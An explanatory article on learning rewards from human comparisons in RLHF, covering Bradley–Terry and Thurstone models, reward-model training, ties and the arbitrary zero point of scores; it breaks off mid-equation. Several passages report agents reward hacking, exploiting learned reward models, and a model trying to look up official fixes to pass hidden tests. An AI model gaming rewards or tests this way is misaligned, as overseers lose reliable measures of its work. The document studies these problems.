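# Learning what is good from comparisons rather than numerical rewards

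## Rewards, ratings and comparisons

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act by trial and error, using a number that scores each attempt. For many goals, nobody can supply that number directly, but a person can pick the better of two attempts. A learning system can then infer a general standard of what is good from thousands of these choices. Most systems that companies train on human preferences, especially chatbots, learn this way. The statistical methods come from mid-twentieth-century work on how to turn choices into a scale.

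### Agent, policy, reward and return

The system that learns is called the agent. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on training language models, starts with the example of a thermostat that tries to keep a room at 70°F. At each step, the thermostat reads the temperature (the state) and turns the heater on or off (the action). Its policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state. One policy is to turn the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise, and another is to flip a coin. After each action, the thermostat receives a reward, a number for how good that step was. For example, the reward could be 1 when the room is within a degree of the target and 0 otherwise.

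The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole run. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, usually makes later rewards count for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a room that starts cold and then spends two steps at the right temperature gives a return of 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. An untrained thermostat switches at random, and the temperature fluctuates. Training makes the actions that led to higher returns more probable, until the policy settles into sensible behaviour. The procedure works the same way even when the rewards come from very different sources.

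Sometimes the environment computes a numerical reward. A game keeps a score, and a test suite reports whether a program passes. When software can check success like this, researchers call the reward verifiable. In other cases an evaluator, who may be a person or another model, gives feedback. The evaluator can give a single option a rating, such as four out of five, or make a comparison by looking at two options side by side and saying which is better. Computed rewards and ratings are absolute feedback, since each attaches a number to one option on its own. A comparison is relative feedback because it judges an option only against another.

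### Why the reward is often hard to write down

Most goals, unlike a thermostat's, can't be written in a line of code. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is unclear how to express "clean" in those terms. A designer can write a rough approximation, but the robot will then optimise the approximation instead of the intended goal.

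Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe agents that piled up intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal, and agents that quit a game early to escape penalties. This is usually called reward hacking. A reward that arrives only on success may be too rare to learn from, so designers add smaller rewards for behaviour that normally goes along with success. The survey traces part of the problem to these added rewards, which the agent may learn to collect for their own sake.

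Another approach is to show the agent what to do, which works well for some tasks. But this needs a competent demonstrator, and an agent that learns by imitation struggles to do better than its teacher. For a simulated robot with many joints and a body nothing like a human one, there may be no demonstrator. Giving feedback on the agent's own attempts requires less of people, because they only have to recognise good behaviour.

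### From preference-based learning to short video clips

In the first systems of this kind, people gave the rewards themselves. TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, learned from a human trainer's running signals of approval. In 2011, Akrour and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues independently proposed what became preference-based reinforcement learning. Kaufmann and colleagues describe this as inferring the objective from qualitative judgments, such as which of two behaviours is better, instead of from numerical rewards.

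These early systems were small. In 2012 and 2014, Akrour's group worked on control problems with four degrees of freedom and on small discrete problems, and assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of hand-coded features. In 2012, Wilson and colleagues asked for preferences between short stretches of behaviour, but they tested the method on simulated answers drawn from their own statistical model.

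Christiano, Leike and their co-authors, at OpenAI and DeepMind, wanted to use the idea with deep neural networks. Agents built on these networks need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, more than anyone can watch, so the researchers had people judge a tiny sample and trained a second network, a reward model, to score the rest. Three processes ran at the same time. The agent acted and adjusted its policy to earn more predicted reward. The system picked pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's recent behaviour and sent them to a person to compare. The reward model kept updating to fit all the answers so far, using the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that links the difference between two scores to the chance that one option is chosen over the other.

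The evaluators were mostly contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task. They could prefer either clip, call the two equal, or say they could not compare them, in which case the researchers dropped the pair from the data. They took three to five seconds per answer on average. Most of the tests used tasks that already had a reward function, which the researchers hid from the agent and used only to measure the result.

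| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 per task | Close to training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Substantial learning on most; never beat the first level of Qbert |
| Backflips by a simulated robot | 900 | Consistent backflips after less than an hour of feedback |
| Running on one leg | 800 | Learned in under an hour |
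| Keeping level with other cars in a racing game | About 1,300 | Mostly succeeded; changes of background confused the agent |

People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and the runs with a known reward took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. People remember the backflip because nobody had a reward function for it. In two cases, human judgment worked better than the alternatives. A four-legged robot learned better from contractors told to prefer it "standing upright" than from simulated answers computed from the true reward. In the racing game Enduro, evaluators favoured any progress towards overtaking, so the agent could learn long before it managed to pass a car.

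The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Each result with real human feedback on the standard tasks comes from a single run. The authors supplied the comparisons for two of the robotics tasks and for all three of the new behaviours. On most Atari games, human answers did about as well as simulated ones or slightly worse. The experiment did show that the approach could work at this scale and at a tolerable price. The authors estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing.

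When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model learned only part of the true objective, and an agent that maximised that part could behave very strangely. One Pong player learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it repeated the same volley indefinitely. They concluded that people have to keep giving feedback as the agent changes.

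### The sequence for a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) began as another name for learning from relative feedback, but many writers now use it for other kinds of human feedback too. The setting is simpler with language models. The prompt serves as the state and the complete response is a single action, usually with one reward and no discounting.

The standard recipe dates from around the release of ChatGPT, and its model is InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022. It starts from a network that has learned to predict text and has then practised on roughly 10,000 examples of instructions with good answers. From there, with the figures that Lambert gives:

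1. Sample responses. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, for instance a request to explain to a child why the sky is blue.
2. Collect comparisons. An evaluator reads the answers and marks which is better.
3. Fit a reward model. A copy of the language model learns to give any response a score, such that preferred responses tend to come out higher. InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts for this.
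4. Train the policy. The language model answers a further set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The last step carries a brake. The reward model is only an approximation of what people want, and a policy that pursues its scores without limit will find the places where it is wrong. So the quantity to maximise is

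average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A large β keeps the policy near its starting point, and a small one leaves it freer to chase reward.

In the second step, the evaluator says only that one answer is better than another. In the fourth, the policy receives a score for a single answer, as if the environment had computed it. That score depends on both the evaluator's judgments and the assumptions of the statistical model that connects scores to choices.

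### Present uses

Comparisons no longer dominate this kind of training as they did in 2022. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, still used about a million preference pairs and only about 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards. The Chinese company DeepSeek then built its R1 model around a long run of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and added preference reward models near the end to refine it. Training on verifiable or rubric-graded tasks was a standard stage by late 2026, according to *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026). In that study, training on a single set of software tasks raised an already strong model's score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro V2 from 86.9% to 92.1%.

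Automatic checks now cover mathematics, code and much of the work that models do with tools. In one stage of training for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), an open model from the chip company NVIDIA, the model repaired a code repository over many turns, and hidden tests then returned a pass or a fail. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to such training, points out that a program gives the same verdict every time and costs almost nothing to run, while a policy can exploit flaws in a learned reward model. Models can cheat on automatic checks too, so NVIDIA's engineers had to delete the later history of each repository to stop the model from looking up the official fix. This method is also limited to tasks that a program can check, which mostly excludes open-ended helpfulness.

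Comparisons are still used in RLHF. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) was trained in two stages on software and other tasks, then in a separate RLHF stage aimed at instruction-following, robustness and the general quality of interaction. The evaluator in these pipelines is often a model trained on human preference data. For *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), such a model compared every pair of the responses sampled for a prompt. People also still compare responses directly, to produce training data and to rank finished systems. Arena, a company that grew out of a public website where visitors vote between two models' answers, reached about $100 million in annualised revenue in 2026 from selling such tests.

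In *Lecture 8*, a 2026 lecture on preference data, Lambert reports that almost everyone who gathers human preferences trains on pairwise choices and keeps ratings as secondary data. The thumbs-up button in many products is a rating with only two grades, and some methods train on it. Grading is also widely used again in the form of rubrics. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that a rubric breaks the quality of a response into explicit criteria, a language model judges each one, and the results are combined into a single reward. For tasks that are hard to verify, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaced the conventional reward model, which is trained on extensive human annotation, with a model that uses rubrics to evaluate responses.

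Some reward models combine ratings and comparisons. The chat reward model for Nemotron 3 Ultra takes two responses together and produces a score for each as well as a ranking. Its successor, in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), compares every response with one fixed response from another company's model and averages its scores over a rubric, which could reasonably be called either a rating or a comparison.

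### Three questions about a comparison

A comparison directly addresses which of two answers is better. If an evaluator reads answers A and B to a medical question and picks A, then A is better, unless the evaluator made a mistake.

Choosing response A over response B doesn't show how much better A is. The choice looks the same whether A is slightly clearer or B is dangerous. Some interfaces also let raters record the strength of their preference. Anthropic's early work on its Claude models used an eight-point scale that ran from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other. But the usual next step, as Lambert notes, is to reduce such answers to "chosen" and "rejected".

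Comparing two answers does not establish whether either is good. Both could be wrong, and the evaluator would still pick the less bad one. The 2017 experiment had the same limitation. Adding a constant to every reward would not have changed any predicted choice between clips of equal length, so the comparisons could not determine the zero point. The researchers set it by making the average reward zero.

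## Turning comparisons into scores

A reward model gives each response a number, but its training data only record which of two responses an evaluator preferred. These preferences can be converted into scores because people disagree with each other and with their own earlier answers, and do so more often when two responses are close in quality. The share of judgments favoring each response therefore helps indicate how much better one is than the other. If every evaluator always picked the better response, a thousand judgments of the same pair would reveal no more than one.

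### Thurstone's noisy scale

The psychologist Louis Thurstone built a method of measurement on this idea in 1927. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, considered an observer who compares things such as handwriting samples and sometimes reverses a verdict when the same pair comes round again. The explanation was that each look at a sample produces a slightly different impression of its excellence. The impressions cluster around a typical one, which serves as the sample's value on the scale. On each occasion the observer picks whichever sample makes the stronger impression:

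A beats B when r_A + noise_A > r_B + noise_B

Here r_A and r_B are the fixed values, and the noise is different at every look. Thurstone gave the noise a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and treated this as part of the definition of the scale. In the simplest case, the noise has the same spread for every sample and the two impressions are independent. The distance between two samples then follows from the proportion of wins:

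r_A − r_B = 1.414 × z

The unit is the spread of a single impression, and z is the point on a standard bell curve where the area below it equals the proportion of wins. For 75% wins, z is 0.67. The factor of 1.414 (the square root of two) appears because the difference between two noisy impressions varies more than either impression does.

Both simplifying assumptions can fail. An observer in a generous mood may overrate both samples at once, so the two impressions are not independent. The spread of impressions can also differ between samples. A companion paper, *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, gives an example with three samples, in which B is one unit better than A, C is one and a half units better than B, and the spread grows by half at each step. As a result, B beats A 71% of the time, and C beats B equally often. Someone who assumed equal spread would wrongly place the three samples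 at equal intervals.

Thurstone's theory started with one observer who judges the same pair many times, but preference data for language models usually come from many people who each judge a pair once. Thurstone thought the method would carry over to a group unless the group was "split in some curious way" by prejudices. For example, suppose 75% of evaluators always prefer the shorter of two answers and 25% always prefer the longer. The proportions would be the same if every evaluator were unsure and mildly favoured the shorter one. One response is to stop giving each option a single value. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a reward model to produce a distribution of possible ratings for each response, which can have separate peaks when evaluators disagree.

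### From noise to the Bradley–Terry model

The formula behind most reward models has a separate history. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published it in 1928 in work on chess, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. It gives each option a positive strength π, and the chance of winning is the option's share of the total strength:

P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects arguments that lead to this formula. One starts from Thurstone's noisy impressions and changes only the shape of the noise. If an impression is the average of many small stimuli, its noise is approximately normal. If it is the strongest of those stimuli, the noise typically follows a Gumbel distribution, a bell curve with a longer tail on the high side.

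With Gumbel noise, the chance that the impression of A falls below a level x is exp(−π_A e^(−x)), where π_A = e^(r_A). For A to win, its impression must land at some level x while B's falls below x. So one multiplies the density of A's impression at x by the chance that B's is lower, and adds this up over all levels:

P(A beats B) = ∫ π_A e^(−x) exp(−π_A e^(−x)) × exp(−π_B e^(−x)) dx

= π_A ∫ e^(−x) exp(−(π_A + π_B) e^(−x)) dx

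= π_A / (π_A + π_B)

The last step uses the substitution u = e^(−x), which turns the integral into 1/(π_A + π_B). Dividing the top and bottom by π_A gives the form that reward models use:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference, usually written σ(r_A − r_B). Equivalently, the log-odds that A beats B are r_A − r_B.

Suppose A beats B 75% of the time. The odds are three to one, so the gap between their scores is ln 3, or about 1.10. If B also beats C 75% of the time, that gap is ln 3 as well. The gap between A and C is then 2 ln 3 = ln 9, which means odds of nine to one, and the model predicts that A beats C 90% of the time even if nobody has compared them. In Thurstone's version one adds the z values instead. Twice 0.674 is 1.35, and 91% of a bell curve lies below that point. Longer chains of 75% steps give:

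| Steps between the two options | Bradley–Terry | Thurstone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 90% | 91.1% |
| 3 | 96.4% | 97.8% |
| 4 | 98.8% | 99.7% |

The versions differ mainly in how likely they make upsets between very unequal options. When two options are four steps apart, the weaker one wins about one time in 82 under Bradley–Terry and one in 290 under Thurstone's model. Hamilton and colleagues note that the two usually give very similar results when fitted to real data. Using the Bradley–Terry formula doesn't require believing that human impressions follow a Gumbel distribution, and some of its other justifications don't involve noise at all. One is based on the requirement that each option's expected number of wins equal its actual number. Of all the win probabilities that satisfy this, Bradley–Terry's have the highest entropy, which roughly means that they add the fewest further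 assumptions.

### Fitting a reward model

To train a reward model, engineers choose the scores that make the evaluators' actual verdicts as probable as possible. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, derives the usual training loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the evaluator's choice:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the average loss. If d is the gap r_chosen − r_rejected, the gradient for one pair is

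−(1 − σ(d)) × ∇θ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Each training step moves against the gradient, so it raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's. The factor 1 − σ(d) is the probability that the model gave to the opposite verdict, and it sets how hard the pair pulls:

| Gap d before the update | Probability given to the evaluator's choice | Loss | Pull, 1 − σ(d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.2 | 10% | 2.30 | 0.90 |
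| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2.2 | 90% | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Pairs that the model already ranks confidently and correctly contribute very little to training, because the model already predicted the verdict. Some variants change this. For example, the loss in *APLOT* (2025) subtracts a margin from the score gap, so a pair keeps at least half its maximum influence until the gap exceeds the margin.

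A contrary verdict on a confident pair moves the scores a lot. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) shows that swapping the chosen and rejected responses multiplies the gradient by −e^d, where d is the gap between their scores. A contrary verdict therefore pulls nine times as hard as the expected one at a gap of 2.2, and 148 times as hard at a gap of 5. The scores settle where the opposing pulls balance. At a gap of 2.2, the model predicts one contrary verdict in ten, and its pull of 0.9 cancels the nine pulls of 0.1 from the expected verdicts. But this also means that a careless mistake on an easy pair can move the model much further than a correct answer would have.

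Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) found in *When Distance Distracts* that the size of the other factor in the gradient depends on how far apart the two responses are in the network's internal representation. A refusal and a compliant answer to a harmful request are far apart, whereas two programs that differ by a single bug are close together. So the second pair gets a much weaker update even when the model is equally wrong about both. On RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models, reasoning problems had the closest pairs and the smallest gradients. In some tests with two small language models, dividing each pair's contribution by the distance between its responses raised accuracy on the reasoning problems by more than 5%.

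Engineers also have to decide how to count related comparisons. For InstructGPT, people ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. These pairs overlap heavily, and the reward model overfitted when the engineers shuffled them into the data as if they were independent. So the engineers kept all the pairs from each prompt together and averaged their losses.

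### Scoring responses nobody has compared

Bradley and Terry's method ranks a fixed list of players by giving each a separate strength. In *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022), the average player has a strength of 1, so any other player's strength is the odds of beating the average player. Public chatbot leaderboards work similarly. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) cites one with 130 language models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, with each model compared over 26,000 times on average.

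This approach requires that, however the players are divided into two groups, someone in each group has beaten someone in the other. Otherwise some of the scores have no finite value. For example, nothing in the data limits how strong an unbeaten player might be. In preference data for language models, a response typically appears in only one comparison, so it has either no losses or no wins, and its individual strength can't be estimated. A list of strengths also wouldn't cover new responses, which a reward model is meant to score.

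A reward model avoids both problems by calculating the score from the text. It is usually a language model with one small extra layer. The language model reads the prompt and the response and produces a long vector of numbers h, and the extra layer computes

r = w · h + b

where the weights w and the constant b are the same for every response. A statistician, A. Springall, proposed a simpler version in 1973, in which a player's strength was a weighted sum of known features. In a reward model, the network learns the features as well. Since all responses share the same parameters, a verdict on two explanations of photosynthesis also changes the scores of explanations of gravity. A new response gets its score from whatever it has in common with the responses that people did compare. The score is less trustworthy for a response unlike any of them.

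Sun and colleagues give conditions under which this works in theory. If the true reward varies smoothly with the vector h, and evaluators mostly compare responses of fairly similar quality, a suitable network recovers the differences in reward more and more accurately as the data grow. The second condition matters because very lopsided comparisons give poor estimates of the gap in reward. For example, win rates of 99% and 99.9% are hard to tell apart in a sample, but they correspond to gaps of 4.6 and 6.9.

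### When one set of scores can reproduce every comparison

Even with unlimited data, a single set of scores may be unable to match the evaluators' choices. Strang, Abbott and Thomas (2020), in *The Network HHD*, prove exactly when it can. They assume that comparisons connect all the options, directly or through others, and that no option wins every time against another. Then Bradley–Terry scores that reproduce all the probabilities exist if and only if the log-odds sum to zero round every cycle. For three options, with L_AB for the log-odds that A beats B, this means

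L_AB + L_BC + L_CA = 0

If scores exist, the log-odds around a cycle of three options sum to (r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A) = 0, and longer cycles cancel in the same way. Conversely, if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle, we can construct the scores. We give one option a score of zero and find each other option's score by adding up the log-odds along a chain of comparisons that leads to it. Every chain to the same option gives the same score, so the scores are consistent. They are also unique, except that we can add the same constant to all of them. When the probability for every pair is known, we only need to check groups of three.

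The condition fails for three evaluators who rank A, B and C as follows:

- the first prefers A to B to C;
- the second prefers B to C to A;
- the third prefers C to A to B.

Each of the three evaluators is consistent, but two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The log-odds for each pair is ln 2, and the three sum to 3 ln 2, or about 2.08. No set of scores can reproduce these preferences, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. Giving all three options the same score predicts a 50-50 split for pairs that split 67 to 33.

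Scores can also fail when the order is clear. Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 75% of the time. The log-odds around the cycle add up to ln 3 + ln 3 − ln 3, which is 1.10 instead of the zero that scores require. Two gaps of ln 3 imply that A should beat C 90% of the time. If evaluators compare the three pairs equally often, the best-fitting scores predict 68% for A against B, 68% for B against C and 82% for A against C. These scores give the right order but get all three probabilities wrong. They would also change if the same evaluators compared a different mix of pairs.

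Changing the shape of the noise doesn't help in either case. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) places Bradley–Terry and Thurstone's model in one family, where the chance of winning rises with the difference between two scores. Any such model must give A a better chance against C than against B when B scores higher than C. The choice of noise matters only in milder cases, such as when A beats B 75% of the time, B beats C 75%, and A beats C 91.1%. Equal-noise Thurstone scores reproduce these rates, but Bradley–Terry scores narrowly miss them.

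Ordinary preference data are rarely enough to check the condition, because a single verdict on a pair is too little to estimate a probability. A reward model scores every response whether or not the condition holds.

### Ties

Thurstone's observers could not answer "equal", and the standard Bradley–Terry model does not allow ties either. The 2017 experiment with video clips counted a tie as half a win for each side. Two older extensions of the model give ties their own probability, and *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) adapts both to language models.

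The first, by Rao and Kupper in 1967, in effect requires a clear lead. A wins only if its noisy impression exceeds B's by more than a threshold α, and anything closer is a tie. The chance that A wins falls from σ(r_A − r_B) to σ(r_A − r_B − α). The second, by Davidson in 1970, adds a term for ties to the total strength:

P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B + ν√(π_A π_B))

The chance of a tie has ν√(π_A π_B) on top instead, so ties are most common between equal options. With α = ln 2 and ν = 1, two equal options each win a third of the time and tie a third of the time under both models. The models diverge when A is nine times as strong as B:

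| | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao–Kupper | 82% | 13% | 5% |
| Davidson | 69% | 23% | 8% |

A wins nine times as often as B under Davidson's model, as in the original model, but more than fifteen times as often under Rao and Kupper's. Davidson wanted to keep the ratio of wins equal to the ratio of strengths, a principle from the psychologist Duncan Luce that also applies to choices from longer lists.

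A tie is evidence that the gap between the two options is small, and engineers lose this information if they discard the pair or force evaluators to choose. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) reports benefits from modelling ties in reward learning, but leaves the use of human-labelled data with ties to future work.

### Whether the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues question whether reward modelling needs the Bradley–Terry model. They argue that a reward model is used to pick out good responses, so it only needs to rank responses correctly. Replacing every true score r with a strictly increasing function of r, such as r³, changes the win probabilities but not which response is best.

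They therefore tried a plain classifier. It takes each response separately, labeled 1 if an evaluator chose it and 0 if an evaluator rejected it, and learns to predict the label. The classifier's log-odds serve as the score. The classifier ignores which responses were paired and estimates how often a response is chosen over a typical alternative. This approach works with almost any standard classification method, but the score depends on which alternatives each response happened to be compared with.

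The researchers compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs, using six language models' responses to prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness collections. An existing reward model replaced human evaluators and supplied the "true" scores. To imitate human error, the researchers made wrong verdicts more likely when two scores were close, with overall error rates from 5% to 38%. For each test prompt, every trained model picked the response it rated highest out of 500, and the researchers looked up that response's true score.

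The classifiers generally did better than Bradley–Terry, and with about 30% of the verdicts wrong, they did so with anywhere from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons. Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than about 10% were wrong. The researchers' explanation is that an average win rate varies less than the result of a particular match-up, so it is easier to learn from noisy data.

It is surprising that the classifier did better, because the simulated evaluators followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, as the other method assumes. But real evaluators may make other kinds of error, and the reward models were small networks that used fixed vectors from another model, unlike the large ones companies train.

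Picking the best of 500 responses also depends only on their order, while reinforcement learning maximises an average. Suppose one policy always gives a response that scores 2, and another gives responses that score 1 and 2.8 equally often. The first has the higher average, 2 against 1.9. Replacing each score r with e^r keeps the responses in the same order but changes the averages to 7.4 and 9.6, so the second policy now has the higher average. A policy free to give any response would maximise its average under either set of scores by always giving the top one. But in RLHF, the penalty for moving away from the starting model keeps the policy spread over many responses, so the sizes of the gaps between scores affect what it learns.

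## Whether any option is good enough

Suppose a patient asks a chatbot how much of a medicine to take. One answer recommends ten times the safe dose and another recommends fifty times, so the evaluator picks the first. On a different question, both answers are accurate, and the evaluator picks the clearer one. Both choices produce the same kind of label. The Bradley–Terry model gives the first answer a 73% chance of winning whether the two scores are −9 and −10 or 10 and 9, so the comparisons can't show which pair of scores belongs to the overdoses.

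Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the general proof. Take any reward r(x, y) for response y to prompt x, and add an amount c(x) that depends only on the prompt. For two responses A and B, the gap is then

[r(x, A) + c(x)] − [r(x, B) + c(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

The predicted choices depend only on the gap between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Adding the same amount to both scores leaves the gap unchanged, so collecting more comparisons can't determine that amount, which can also differ from prompt to prompt. A score of 4 on one prompt and 2 on another therefore doesn't mean that the first response is better. A reward model does give every response a definite score, but the overall level for each prompt depends on how the network happens to generalise, and evaluators never test it directly.

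### Where the constant cancels

In the usual form of RLHF, with its penalty for moving away from the starting model, this does no harm. Written out for one prompt, the quantity to maximise is

Σ π(y) × [r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))]

where π is the policy, π_ref is the reference policy (normally the starting model), the sum runs over all responses and the probabilities π(y) add up to one. At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one response to another can't bring any gain. So the following quantity must be equal for all responses:

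r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) − β

Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Adding c to every reward multiplies each weight by exp(c/β), but it multiplies Z by the same factor, and the two cancel.

For example, suppose the reference policy gives response A 80% of the time and B 20%, their scores are 0 and 2, and β is 1. The weights are 0.8 and 0.2 × 7.39 = 1.48, so the best policy gives B 65% of the time. Scores of 100 and 102 give the same 65%, because the added 100 cancels out. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, relies on this cancellation.

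The constant c(x) cancels because the policy must answer each prompt exactly once. It receives c(x) whatever it answers, so the constant doesn't favor any response. Because it must answer, a policy whose only options are two overdoses will recommend one of them.

### Tasks that can end early

Adding a constant to every reward does matter when an agent's choices affect how many rewards it collects. Suppose one run takes two steps and earns 5 in total, while another takes ten steps and earns 3. Adding 1 to the reward for every step changes the totals to 7 and 13, so the longer run is now better. But if evaluators compare three-step clips, the change adds 3 to each clip's total, and the predicted choices stay the same.

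*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent that loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, so its best policy is to take the shortest route. If the learned reward is 2 higher at every step, the agent gains 1 point per step, and its best policy is never to reach the goal. The researchers ran into this problem in experiments on small grid worlds, where the standard method performed extremely badly unless they corrected for it.

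One correction is to make every run the same length, as Christiano and colleagues did. Another is to let clips continue after the task has ended, with idle steps that always earn zero. A three-step clip that reaches the goal on its first step then contains one ordinary step and two idle ones. Adding a constant c to the reward for ordinary steps adds c to this clip's total, but 3c to the total of a three-step clip in which the task is still running. Comparisons between such clips can therefore reveal the constant. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this on 30 random grid worlds with simulated preferences in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023). The idle steps moved the learned scores towards the right level, but not all the way, and they warn that agents trained like this often still have an arbitrary tendency to seek or avoid the end of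 the task.

### What people judge when they compare clips

These calculations assume that people prefer the clip with the higher sum of rewards. Knox and colleagues doubted this in their 2022 paper. In their grid world, each step has a reward of −1, so a two-step clip that heads straight for the goal and one that heads directly away from it both total −2. Most people would prefer the first. In another example, one car speeds towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it, while another escapes a crash with a scrape. The second car has lost points for the scrape and the first has not yet lost any for the crash, so the first has the higher sum of rewards.

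The researchers proposed that people judge regret instead, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible decisions. If actions have predictable results, the formula is

regret = V(start) − [sum of rewards in the clip + V(end)]

where V is the total reward that an ideal agent would collect from that point on. For a start ten steps from the goal, V(start) is −10. The clip that heads for the goal ends eight steps away, so its regret is −10 − (−2 − 8) = 0. The other clip ends twelve steps away, which gives −10 − (−2 − 12) = 4. The regret model puts these numbers into the same logistic formula, and the clip with less regret is more likely to win.

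To compare the two accounts, the researchers taught people a delivery game in which a van earns $50 for reaching its destination and loses $50 for hitting a sheep. Smaller amounts depend on the road surface, coins and roadblocks. After they removed people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. They measured how well each model predicted preferences it had not been fitted to, using the same kind of loss as for reward models:

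| Model of the choice | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.69 |
| Sum of rewards | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

The regret model predicted people's choices modestly better. Its loss of 0.57 corresponds to giving their actual choices a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for summed rewards. When the researchers trained agents on these preferences, both models led to near-optimal driving with enough data, and the regret model succeeded more often with only about 20 to 90 preferences. The summed-reward model did worse than random driving without the extra pairs that the researchers had collected to help it. However, the regret model assumes that people can recognise good decisions. This was easier for the participants, who knew the true rewards and could see the whole map, than it would be in an unfamiliar task.

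Regret also solves the problem of varying length, at least in theory. If changing the reward per step changes the best policy, it also changes which clips have zero regret, and therefore the preferences. The researchers proved that unlimited regret-based preferences over all pairs of clips determine which policies are best. However, zero regret only means that no better decision was available. For a single prompt, the regret of a response is the best available score minus its own score, so adding a constant to every score leaves regret unchanged. The smallest overdose therefore has zero regret if every available answer is an overdose.

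In 2023, Knox and colleagues asked what happens when people judge by regret and engineers treat the learned scores as ordinary reward. Each score then estimates how much an action loses compared with the best one. If an agent takes the highest-scoring action at every step, adding the same constant to every score doesn't change its choices. If it adds up the scores over time instead, errors that shift them all up or down matter. The agent will circle forever if it can find a loop with a positive total, and will head for an exit if every loop has a negative total. The two ways of using the scores gave different results in 75 of 1,080 runs, and the rule about loops correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of those.

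Later work has proposed other accounts. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) assumes that people judge a clip by adding its rewards to their own estimate of the final state's value. This estimate may be wrong, so a preference can reflect mistaken beliefs as well as goals. *SP3O* (2026) uses a model between summed reward and regret. It takes the future into account but requires less knowledge of how the environment works.

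Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to change people's choices to fit a preference model. Showing participants each clip's summed reward or regret moved their choices towards that measure, as did training them to calculate it. Changing the question had a smaller effect. "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers towards summed reward, but "Which path reflects better decision-making?" produced no statistically significant shift towards regret in the same game. These last two experiments had only nine or ten people per group. Participants trained to judge by summed reward followed that model more closely, but the rewards learned from their answers led to worse driving than those learned from the control group's answers. The researchers attribute this to the information that summed-reward preferences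 leave out. Even evaluators who behave exactly as the model assumes can't provide information about a constant that the model cancels.

### Refusing, acting and releasing an output

The zero point also matters when a system has to decide whether to use any of its options or instead refuse a request, pass a customer to a human, or hold back a draft. A rule such as "release anything that scores above zero" is unjustified if the zero point is arbitrary. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) makes this point about raw Bradley–Terry scores and recommends calibrating them before using them for safety checks or for routing requests.

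The simplest source of the missing information is a button that rejects both responses. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, treat "neither" as an extra option with a score fixed at zero. The chance that an evaluator picks A is then

P(A) = exp(r_A) / (1 + exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

where the 1 is exp(0), the weight of rejecting both. Lowering both scores by 3 now changes the predictions:

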